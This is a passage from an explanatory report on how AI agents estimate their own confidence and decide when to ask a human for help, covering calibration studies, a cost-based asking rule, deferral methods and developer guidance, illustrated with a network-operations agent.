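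In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared the methods that need no training. They ran five mostly small models on 478 tasks from four datasets, such as changing an airline booking for a simulated customer under the airline's rules. For each task they recorded one main run and three more for comparison, then measured how well each score predicted whether the main run had succeeded.

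| Method | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model assesses its own run | One call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and six comparisons by a small language model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement between the actions taken | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between outcomes, as judged by another model | Three runs and three calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

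These averages overstate performance because they use the highest-scoring variant of the method for each model and dataset, which nobody could have known beforehand. The uncertainty in a typical cell was also about ±0.10, so the gap between 0.691 and 0.705 means very little. The table does support starting with self-assessment, which did about as well as agreement between actions but needs one call instead of three complete runs.

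Each method also performed badly in at least one setting. Results for token probabilities depended on how the researchers combined the turns of a conversation. For one model on telephone-support tasks, averaging over the turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228, meaning that higher confidence tended to accompany failure. The AUROC for agreement between outcomes fell to 0.342 for a model that succeeded on 11% of the same tasks, because the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another. Self-assessment often performed poorly on the airline tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that a company should validate any such score on its own model and tasks, and their results strongly support this. They also computed every score after the run had ended, which is too late to help an engineer decide whether to approve a rollback.

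### Separate figures for the request and the action

A single low confidence figure can mean that the action is difficult or that the request is vague. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report the two separately. At each step, the agent first rated how incomplete the request was, with 0 for fully specified, 0.5 for at least one open preference and 1 for missing critical details. It then proposed an action and rated its confidence in it. If the request's rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification instead of acting.

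Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, after making half of the requests vague. A shopping request might no longer specify colour or material, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The two comparison methods asked for only one confidence figure. One discarded the figure after each step, and the other kept it in the agent's history.

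The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned a vague task (precision) with the share of vague tasks on which it asked (recall). A perfect score is 1. On the household tasks, separate figures gave an average F1 of 0.68, which was 73% higher than the method that discarded its confidence and 36% higher than the one that kept it. On the shopping tasks, the average was 0.455.

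The models behind those averages differed widely. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked about roughly 83% of the vague requests, and 69% of its questions concerned a request that was vague. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the vague shopping requests but 48% of the vague household ones, and 94% of its questions on the household tasks were justified. Separate figures therefore help, but an agent may still be confident that it understands a request that lacks important details.

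The split did not eliminate overconfidence either. Matsnev plotted confidence in the action against actual success for GPT-5.1, and every method was overconfident on every set of tasks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

Task success fell slightly as the agents had more to report, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.8% when the agent kept its confidence in its history and 27.0% with separate figures. Matsnev calls this capability dilution and attributes the last 0.8-point drop to the longer prompt. That claim is too strong, because a difference this small over roughly 2,500 runs per method could easily be due to chance. The explanation is still plausible, because in some failed runs the agent reasoned mostly about whether the goal was clear and very little about the action.

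For the network agent, the extra question seems worth asking when a person typed a vague instruction, such as "make the checkout page faster". It adds much less when an alarm started the work and the goal is to stop the errors.

### From one step to a whole task

Suppose the network agent has to move a service to new machines in 40 steps, and each step has a 98% chance of success. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of finishing is 0.98^40, or about 45%. An engineer who sees "98%" beside every step might not realize that the job is more likely to fail than to succeed. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need to be about 99.7% reliable. Small errors in the step figures also compound. If the true rate is 95% instead of 98%, the chance of finishing is only 13%.

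Multiplying the chances of success for each step is correct only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate the error with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps that both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, so multiplying gives 25%, but the task's true chance of success is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but the true chance is zero. The error occurs in both cases even though the figure for each step is perfectly calibrated. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones succeeded*, but these chances are much harder to estimate.

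In practice, errors often cluster. Lin and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. In 62% of runs, the model made no wrong step in the first 20, whereas multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted 49%. At 50 steps, the share was 27% against a predicted 14%. Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences can still overestimate its chance of success, because overconfidence at each step raises the product. In a separate experiment, calibration errors rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 on single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 on chains of four.

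Errors cluster even in very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all, was 85.8%.

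GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models tested, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% when it had to be right on all 16 tries. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be about 70%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on all 16, where independent errors would imply 23%. Both models did better than these predictions because their errors fell repeatedly on the same questions. Still, the gap between them grew from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points when they had to be right every time. A company that runs the same routine task thousands of times should care about the 16-try figure.

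On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Sampling works well for detecting inconsistent answers, but it can miss a mistake the model repeats. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed, and the models had no tools, so these figures do not predict how often an agent will fail at work.

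Designers have several ways to turn the confidence figures for individual steps into one figure for the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last figure, the average and the lowest. If 39 steps have a confidence of 98% and one early step has 50%, the last figure is 98%, the average is 97% and the lowest is 50%, while multiplying all 40 gives 23%. The early step doesn't affect the last figure and barely lowers the average, so the lowest is the most useful of the three for an operator who has to find that step.

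More elaborate methods are designed to track how uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues describe SAUP, which gives more weight to the steps that matter most in context, and UProp, which separates uncertainty that arises at the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted the idea behind SAUP to their customer-service tasks, and the best version averaged an AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than chance. They could not fully reproduce SAUP because their data lacked some of what the original method needs.

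Confidence scores for whole runs can also look better than they are because long runs fail more often. Matsnev replaced the agent's confidences with random numbers and multiplied them together in the same way. On the household tasks, the random scores predicted success with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, about as well as the real ones, so the real scores mostly reflected the length of the run.

Lin and colleagues compared each agent's confidence with a simple rule based only on the number of steps taken. At every step, they asked the agent for the probability that the *whole task* would succeed, which avoids having to multiply the probabilities of individual steps. On the household tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own forecast. For Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast scored 0.293, which is worse than chance (0.5) and means that failed runs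 tended to get higher forecasts than successful ones. On short question-answering tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the forecast ranked runs better than the step count did but greatly overestimated the probability of success.

In all four combinations of model and task tested, the forecasts became more overconfident late in the run. Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points too pessimistic over the first ten steps and 42 points too optimistic over the last ten. This is partly because easy tasks finish early, leaving the difficult ones running, and the agent does not lower its forecast to match. Averaging over the whole run lets the early and late errors partly cancel, so a company should check calibration separately for early and late steps.

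The same runs show why late warnings help little. In runs that contained an error, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about a third of the way through on average, and Llama-3.1-8B about a fifth of the way. Their average stated confidence in the wrong action was about 85%. Both models got back to where they had been before the error in roughly 60% of these runs, but only 10% and 8% of them succeeded, because undoing the error had used up the remaining steps.

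### What the operator reads

A reliable confidence figure can still fail to reach the person who needs it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this loss of information in experiments with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had also computed the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, but they did not show this figure to the participants.

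Across three models, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the usable information the models had about their own reliability. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied whether an answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in an answer closely followed these phrases. It was also higher when explanations were longer, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason for the network agent to state its confidence first and keep the accompanying text short.

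When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing responses, so the data don't show that a live system with matched wording would do as well. The models are also several years old, but the remedy applies to any model whose internal confidence is worth reporting.

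Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Telling a person that the agent is unsure helps only if that person has relevant knowledge to add. The on-call engineer often does, but a temporary replacement from another team may not.

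Unless a model is deliberately designed to signal uncertainty, the wording of its answers is a poor warning of error. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. An operator who kept looking for hesitant language after switching suppliers would miss most mistakes. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the 39% figure does not show that hedging is a sign of error.

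Reporting confidence as a number rather than a phrase lets people check it against results. A phrase such as "fairly confident" may mean 60% to the person who wrote the template and 85% to the engineer who reads it. But phrases are quicker to take in at three in the morning, so a system can use both, provided that the company fixes what each phrase means, for example by reserving "likely" for 70% to 85%.

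The agent should also report the record behind its confidence figure, so that the engineer can see how much evidence supports it. At 8 rollbacks a month, the network agent has a record of 24 after three months. If 18 of them worked, the observed rate is 75%, but the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 90%. The agent should therefore report "18 of 24 worked" rather than "75%" alone.

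Neither form shows the engineer what to do about the doubt. For that, the agent has to name the source of the doubt. A better request for the rollback might read, "The rollback is likely to stop the errors (18 of 24 similar rollbacks worked). The main doubt is whether this release changed stored data, which telemetry does not show. Did it?" The engineer can answer that question without deciding how much to trust a percentage. The agent can name this doubt and ask about it only if its designers have listed stored data as something it cannot see, as the analysis of mutual dependence in the previous section would lead them to do.

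## Deciding when a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the expected improvement from a person's help outweighs the time and effort of getting it. The agent's confidence is only one part of that comparison, even when it is well calibrated. For example, the network agent may be only 70% sure about a fault, but asking may not help if the engineer understands the fault no better. Asking may still be worthwhile when the agent is 90% sure about a rollback, if the engineer could correct it in one sentence.

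The comparison matters for actions that the agent may take alone. At an approval gate, the agent has to ask whatever the calculation shows.

### The asking rule

Suppose the network agent is about to act and has five estimates:

- **p** is the chance that the action fails if the agent goes ahead alone.
- **L** is the loss from a failure.
- **r** is the chance that help prevents a failure that would otherwise happen.
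- **q** is the chance that a reply spoils an action that would have been right.
- **c** is the cost of asking, including the engineer's time and any damage done by the delay.

Acting alone has an expected loss of pL. If the agent asks, the action can still fail in two ways. It may have been going to fail and the help doesn't prevent it, which has probability p(1 − r), or it would have worked and the reply spoils it, which has probability (1 − p)q. The expected loss with asking is therefore L × [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q] + c. The agent should ask when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

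L × (pr − (1 − p)q) > c

The left side is the gain from help, and subtracting the cost c gives the value of asking. The table applies the rule to a failure that costs $1,000 and a question that costs $40.

| Chance of failure alone (p) | Chance that help prevents it (r) | Chance that a reply spoils a right action (q) | Gain from help | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0 | $60 | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | 0 | $30 | No |
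| 10% | 60% | 3% | $33 | No |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | $9 | No |

When replies are harmless (q = 0), the agent should ask if the chance of failure, p, is above c/(Lr). This threshold is 6.7% when help prevents 60% of failures and 40% when it prevents only 10%. The agent should therefore ask about the action with a 10% chance of failure, where a person can prevent most failures, but not about the one with a 30% chance, where a person can prevent few. No single confidence threshold would produce both decisions.

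A 3% chance of a harmful reply looks negligible, but it applies to the 90% of actions that would have worked, and so takes $27 off the $60 gain. Replies do sometimes cause harm, as when a remote worker's wrong information led a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. (The rule assumes that a spoiled action costs as much as any other failure. A designer can use two different losses if that is wrong.)

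The chance that help works depends heavily on the question. A bare request to approve a rollback, sent to someone who has just woken up, might prevent 10% of failures, while asking whether the release changed stored data might prevent 60%. If the rollback has a 10% chance of failure, the first request gains $10 and the second gains $60, so only the second is worth sending. The chance that help works also depends on whether anyone answers. If the engineer replies in time on only 60% of nights, r falls from 60% to 36% and the gain falls from $60 to $36, which no longer covers the cost of asking. A long queue of other requests also lowers r, and it raises c.

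The decision is easy when the possible loss is very small or very large. If a failed restart costs $20, a question that costs $40 isn't worth asking, even when failure is certain. If a bad rollback could cost $100,000, a question with a 0.1% chance of preventing one saves $100 on average, which is more than the $40 it costs to ask. For actions with such large possible losses, a gate that always requires human approval is simpler, and it prevents an error in one of the estimates from stopping the agent from asking.

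The difficult part is estimating p and r. Suppose the company reviews 20 failed rollbacks and judges that the engineer could have prevented 12 of them. The estimate of r is then 60%, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If p is 10%, the gain could be as low as $36 or as high as $81, and at the low end the question isn't worth asking. Overconfidence also distorts the result. An agent that estimates its chance of failure at 4% when it is really 10% calculates a gain of $24 and goes ahead without asking.

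### Equal risk, different decisions

Many oversight systems estimate only the chance of failure and call for help when it crosses a threshold. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) shows why this can go wrong even with a good estimate. In its example, two tasks have the same failure score of 0.82. A stronger helper could still rescue one of them, so the agent should hand it over. The other will fail whoever takes over, so a handoff would be wasted and the agent should stop.

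Recalibrating the score cannot separate these tasks. If recalibration changes 0.82 to 0.65, both tasks now score 0.65, and any threshold still treats them alike. Any correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the designer with the same choice of which groups of tasks to send for help.

The asking rule can give this a dollar value. Suppose two equally common kinds of fault each have a 20% chance of failure, but the engineer can prevent 60% of failures of the first kind and only 10% of the second. With the earlier costs, asking is worth $80 for the first kind and −$20 for the second. An agent that has only the 20% estimate does best by always asking, which is worth $30 per fault on average. If it can also tell the two kinds apart, it does better by asking only about the first, which raises the average to $40.

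Calibration is still useful despite this result. Zhang and colleagues note that the result applies when the designer can set the threshold freely, and not to a rule that uses the probabilities and costs directly. The asking rule does use them directly, so correcting an overconfident p can change whether the agent asks. But calibrating p does not supply r, which the rule still needs from another source.

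To measure how much the missing information matters, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed runs to chosen points and tried every available action from each one: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or stopping. They recorded each result minus penalties for the handoff and for each step. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the expert was idealised so that its mistakes would not limit the results.

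The researchers then trained predictors to choose among the three actions and scored them by regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best one. They changed only what the predictors learned to predict, and kept the inputs, learning method and threshold-setting procedure the same.

| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret in the main test | Regret at points mostly in mid-task |
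|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail alone | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| How well the agent would do alone | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| How much better the expert would do than the agent | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| How well the expert would do | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| How well each of them would do | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Training on the value of intervening rather than on failure cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Training on the difference between expert and agent performance did slightly worse because that difference cannot show when both would do badly and the agent should stop. The asking rule also misses this case because it compares asking only with going ahead. An agent that has a usable fallback state should compare the expected losses of asking, going ahead and falling back.

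The failure predictor performed reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among cases it scored above 0.7, the best action was to hand over in 46% and to stop in 48%, and the two types of case were mixed across the whole range. Recalibrating the agent's confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318.

In another test, the trained controllers ran live on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after each handoff. The controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The controller trained on the results of each action handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. GPT-5.4 may have failed at some tasks that the smaller model would have finished, which is the kind of harm that q measures.

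Part of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to give up. The scoring gave 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for stopping, with small deductions for steps and handoffs. The better controller averaged only 0.03 more than a policy of always stopping at the first decision, and the controller that reacted to risk scored lower than that policy. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of better stopping from that of better handoffs. This matters for the network agent because stopping while the service is down rarely deserves a neutral score of 0. The helper was also another model, so the test did not account for human slowness or distraction.

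The gains were smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a difference that could be due to chance.

On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the only help available was the same model checking its own answer. When the researchers replaced that check with the known correct answers, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, so weak help had probably limited the gain there. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that the failure score already provided most of the information needed for the decision. This is consistent with the rule, since if help worked equally well in every case, r would be constant and the risk of failure would be enough to decide.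 A company whose agent can consult only a second copy of itself would probably gain little from estimating r carefully.

Trying every action roughly doubles the work of collecting the training runs. In a separate test, though, running only a quarter of the extra trials, chosen where the predictor was least certain, kept 92% of the gain. The larger obstacle is that a company cannot rewind a live network to see what would have happened if the agent had asked. The company needs either a good simulator or a method that learns from the questions the agent actually asks.

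### Limiting missed requests

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) offers a method for deciding when an agent should ask that doesn't require a company to put a price on each failure. The company sets the largest share of useful questions that the agent may leave unasked, and the agent asks as rarely as possible within that limit.

Their missed-support error is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone, out of all cases in which help would have materially improved the result. If the engineer's help would have materially improved 50 of the network agent's actions and the agent asked about 45 of them, the error is 10%. Needless questions don't change this figure. Support can come from a person, a tool or another model.

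Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is a threshold on the probability that help would improve the result. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions of three kinds:

| Number of decisions | Chance that help improves the result | Decisions that help would improve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 600 | 1 in 60 | 10 |

If the company tolerates an error of 10%, the agent can skip the 600 decisions in the bottom row, which account for 10 of the 100 useful questions, and ask about the other 400. An agent that chose at random would need to ask 900 questions to reach the same error. Every skipped question saves the engineer the same amount of attention, so the agent should skip the questions least likely to be useful.

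The quantity in the middle column is close to pr in the asking rule, the chance that the agent would fail and that help would prevent the failure. The two rules give the same answer if all failures cause equal losses and replies never do harm, but neither condition holds for the network agent. The missed-support error gives the same weight to an unasked question about a restart as to one about a rollback, and it treats a reply that ruins a good action as merely unhelpful. A company can deal with the unequal losses by setting a different limit for each type of action, but it would have to track harmful replies separately.

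Since nobody knows the true chance that help will matter, the agent has to learn it while working:

1. It decides what it would do alone, and gives the case a score between 0 and 1 for how likely help is to improve the result.
2. If the score reaches the current threshold, it asks. If not, it still asks with a small fixed probability, such as 10%.
3. After each reply, it checks whether the help improved on what it would have done alone.
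4. It adjusts the threshold and, in most versions, the way it calculates the score.

The random questions in step 2 are necessary because the agent learns whether help was useful only when it gets help. Suppose it wrongly gives every rollback a low score. Without random questions, it would never ask about a rollback, so no engineer would correct it and it would have no reason to change the score. Because the agent is confident, nothing else would reveal the mistake until something broke.

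Downward adjustments to the threshold are much larger than upward ones. With a tolerated error of 10%, a 10% chance of a random question and a step size of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.001 when help proves useful in a case above it. When help proves useful in a case below the threshold, the threshold falls by 0.08, so the agent asks more often. The fall is larger because the agent asks about only one in ten of the low-scoring cases, so for each useful answer it gets there, it has probably missed about nine others. If the help was not useful, the threshold does not change.

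Kiyani and colleagues prove that the missed-support error stays below the chosen limit plus a margin, whatever the order or type of cases. The margin shrinks slowly as cases in which help would have been useful accumulate. With the settings above and 95% probability, it is about 77 percentage points after 1,000 such cases, which guarantees almost nothing, and about 6 points after 100,000. The network agent makes 360 changes a month, so the theorem gives it no practical protection, although the method itself may settle much sooner.

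In the experiments, the algorithm's missed-support error settled near the target. The researchers tested three models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini) on four kinds of task: diagnosing patients, answering questions about tables, planning household chores and solving mathematics problems. Depending on the task, the help was further test results, database queries, facts about the house or hints from a stronger reasoner. They first let each model decide for itself when to ask, recorded its missed-support error, and then set that error as the algorithm's limit.

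At equal error, a score learned from a numerical representation of the task led to fewer questions than the model's own decisions about when to ask in all 12 combinations of model and task. A score that applied a learned correction to the model's confidence did so in 11. Confidence alone was unreliable, saving questions in some combinations but leading to many more in others, such as Qwen-2.5-7B answering questions about tables. This agrees with the ALFWorld result, although the methods and tasks differ.

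The comparison shows that an agent can ask fewer questions without making more errors. It doesn't show that the agent can reach a low error with few questions, because the error limit in each case was the model's own error without help. The help came from datasets and software, so these results don't show how people would react to random questions.

An on-call engineer would probably resent questions the agent asks at random, and one woken by such a question at three in the morning may well start ignoring the rest. The company could instead have the engineer review a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking, the next day, and mark those where a question would have helped. This gives up the formal guarantee of random questioning, and hindsight will make some mistakes look more obvious than they were, but it yields similar information without waking anyone.

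### Earlier methods

Researchers considered the value of another decision-maker well before agents ran on language models. In learning to defer, a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to an expert, as a program that reads medical scans might pass some of them to a radiologist. Ideally, the model passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is more likely to be right. It should therefore keep a case at 60% confidence if the expert gets similar cases right only 55% of the time, but hand one over at 90% confidence if the expert gets them right 98% of the time.

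Training a model to do this is harder. The designer wants to minimise the combined mistakes of the model and expert, but that number jumps as the model's settings change, and the usual training methods rely on gradual improvement. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposes a smooth substitute that designers can minimise using only examples of the expert's past decisions. It also proves that the substitute is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the ideal division.

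Later work extended the method to several experts, to numerical predictions, and to two-stage systems in which the designer trains the predictor before the part that assigns cases. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which traces this history, adds that minimising some of the substitutes might not lead to a model that divides the cases perfectly, even when the designer has one available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary over time, as when an on-call shift changes.

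In deferral, the expert's decision replaces the model's, whereas an agent that requests guidance still chooses the action itself. When the engineer says that a release changed stored data, the agent uses that fact to choose a different action. The expert's accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor estimate of r.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The robot acts if the set contains only one action and asks for help if it contains more.

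For the network agent, the method would start with 99 past faults for which the company knows the right action. The model scores several options for each fault. Suppose the right option scored at least 0.20 in 90 of the 99. For a new fault, the agent then keeps every option that scores 0.20 or more. These options will include the right action at least 90% of the time, if new faults resemble the old ones. If a rollback scores 0.55, a restart 0.30 and a reroute 0.15, two options remain and the agent asks for guidance. If the rollback scores 0.85 and the others less than 0.10, the agent goes ahead with the rollback.

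The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are not calibrated. But the size of the set doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be or whether a person would know better. The agent would wake the engineer to choose between two actions that would both work, and would carry out a harmful rollback without asking if it was the only option left in the set.

Two of the later methods that Kiyani and colleagues describe are closer to the asking rule than KnowNo is. One, by Dong and colleagues, keeps a set of intentions the user might have, simulates replies to several candidate questions, and asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking. The other, Calibrate-Then-Delegate, trains a model to predict how much an expert would improve the result and applies its threshold to that prediction.

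Power-grid researchers concentrated on how much of the operator's attention requests take up. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition for agents that ran a simulated grid and could send an operator an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used one unit of a budget representing the operator's attention. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three, and an agent with less than one unit left could not send an alarm.

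An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with the highest score at 35 minutes. An alarm less than 10 minutes ahead would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and one more than 60 minutes ahead would be too vague to act on. An alarm that named the wrong part of the grid scored less. An agent that let the grid black out without a valid alarm lost 200 points, while one that avoided the blackout gained 100.

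The two best agents each kept the grid running through 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner gave valid warnings before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. The winner also sent fewer alarms (0.63 a day, compared with 0.78) and had less than one unit of alarm budget left 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. In one scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, 15 minutes too early to count as a valid warning. It had no budget left for another alarm, and it then made a long series of changes.

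Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm that went off when one power line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 when paired with a capable agent, because that agent often fixed the overloads and the alarms wasted the budget. Adding simulated line failures raised the figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent deals with the easy failures and those that remain are harder to foresee, so a company that upgrades its network agent should not assume that its old rules for when to ask still work.

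A budget also changes what c should include. With three alarms left, c is little more than the operator's time, but with one left and a storm on the way, sending it may leave the agent unable to warn of something worse that night, and c should include that risk. The competition had no human operators, so the figures of three units and 1.5 a day are unmeasured assumptions about attention. Marot and colleagues recommended replacing hand-written alarm rules with learned ones. Kiyani and colleagues now have a method that learns when to ask, but it limits missed requests and lets the number of questions vary, whereas the grid agents had a fixed allowance.

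### When in the task to ask

The value of an answer also changes as work proceeds, because some of that work may depend on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from a task's instructions and supplying it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions for the task. They used 84 tasks, four models and more than 6,000 runs. The agents could not ask for the information, so the results show only the effect of timing.

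The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks in which agents use software tools. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
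| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An answer about the goal was worth nearly as much as complete instructions when it came early, but worth nothing by the time the agent was 70% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to commitment, since almost every action depends on the goal. Only some actions depend on a particular source of data, and an agent can sometimes find the data by exploring.

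The paper concludes that information about data sources keeps its value until about halfway through a task. The table supports this only weakly, since the result of 0.36 at that point is barely above the 0.33 for never receiving the information, and the column rests on 28 combinations of task and model. The paper also claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but its results on software repairs contradict this. On those tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of their actions still had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it, and late answers about data sources and constraints helped as well. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference. The safest conclusion is that agents should ask about the goal early, and that how fast other answers lose value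 depends on the task.

Delay lowers r, the share of failures that an answer would prevent. Suppose an early answer would prevent 60% of failures, but the agent has already done half of the work that depends on the answer and cannot undo it. An answer can now prevent at most 30%. With a 10% chance of failure and a $1,000 loss, the gain from asking falls from $60 to at most $30. This is less than the $40 cost of asking, so the agent may now be right not to ask, even though it should have asked earlier.

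Sometimes the agent should look for an answer before asking, because it may find one itself. If the release notes record whether the format of stored data changed, the network agent can read them in seconds without waking anyone. When facts are missing, it makes sense to search first and, if that fails, ask just before the step that nobody can undo. When the goal is unclear, the agent should ask before it starts, because it can't learn from logs whether the company would accept higher costs for a faster checkout page.

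Models do not follow this pattern on their own. In a separate test, three models each ran 100 sessions on seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but the result gives companies a reason to check when their agents ask as well as how often.

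### What developers tell their models about asking

The companies that build language models also give them written guidance on when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns of an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the document instructs the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

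A useful test for the network agent is whether the right action depends on what the engineer meant by "fix the errors". If a restart is right under every plausible reading, the agent doesn't need to ask. It does need to ask when a rollback would be right under one reading and destructive under another.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for agents that were added to the Spec in September 2025. The model should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. Both principles reduce the number of questions an agent has to ask, because agreeing on a scope settles some in advance and choosing a reversible action lowers L.

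OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to its announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version groups the guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It also clarifies how the model should use judgment in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction and oversight, and changes the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects.

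Such guidance describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow it. General guidance also cannot include the numbers that the asking rule needs, because OpenAI does not know what an hour of failed payments costs a particular company, or whether the engineer on call wrote the release in question. The company has to supply those figures itself, in the agent's instructions or, more reliably, in separate software that decides when the agent must stop and ask.

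## Sharing context through requests, replies and handovers

The value of an answer depends heavily on what the agent's request contains. The same engineer can prevent far more failed rollbacks when the agent asks about stored data than when it asks only for approval.

The network agent has readings from every machine, a record of what it has already tried, and the results of similar attempts. The engineer knows why the company made the release, what colleagues are repairing tonight, and a lot that nobody wrote down. Similarly, a robotaxi measures distances all around it, while a remote worker adds human judgment about things like an unusual road closure, to use Interiano's example.

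Each side also often misses gaps in the other's information. The engineer may assume that the agent has checked the database when it hasn't, and the agent may have no indication that the engineer hasn't looked at a screen for six hours.

### What a request has to convey

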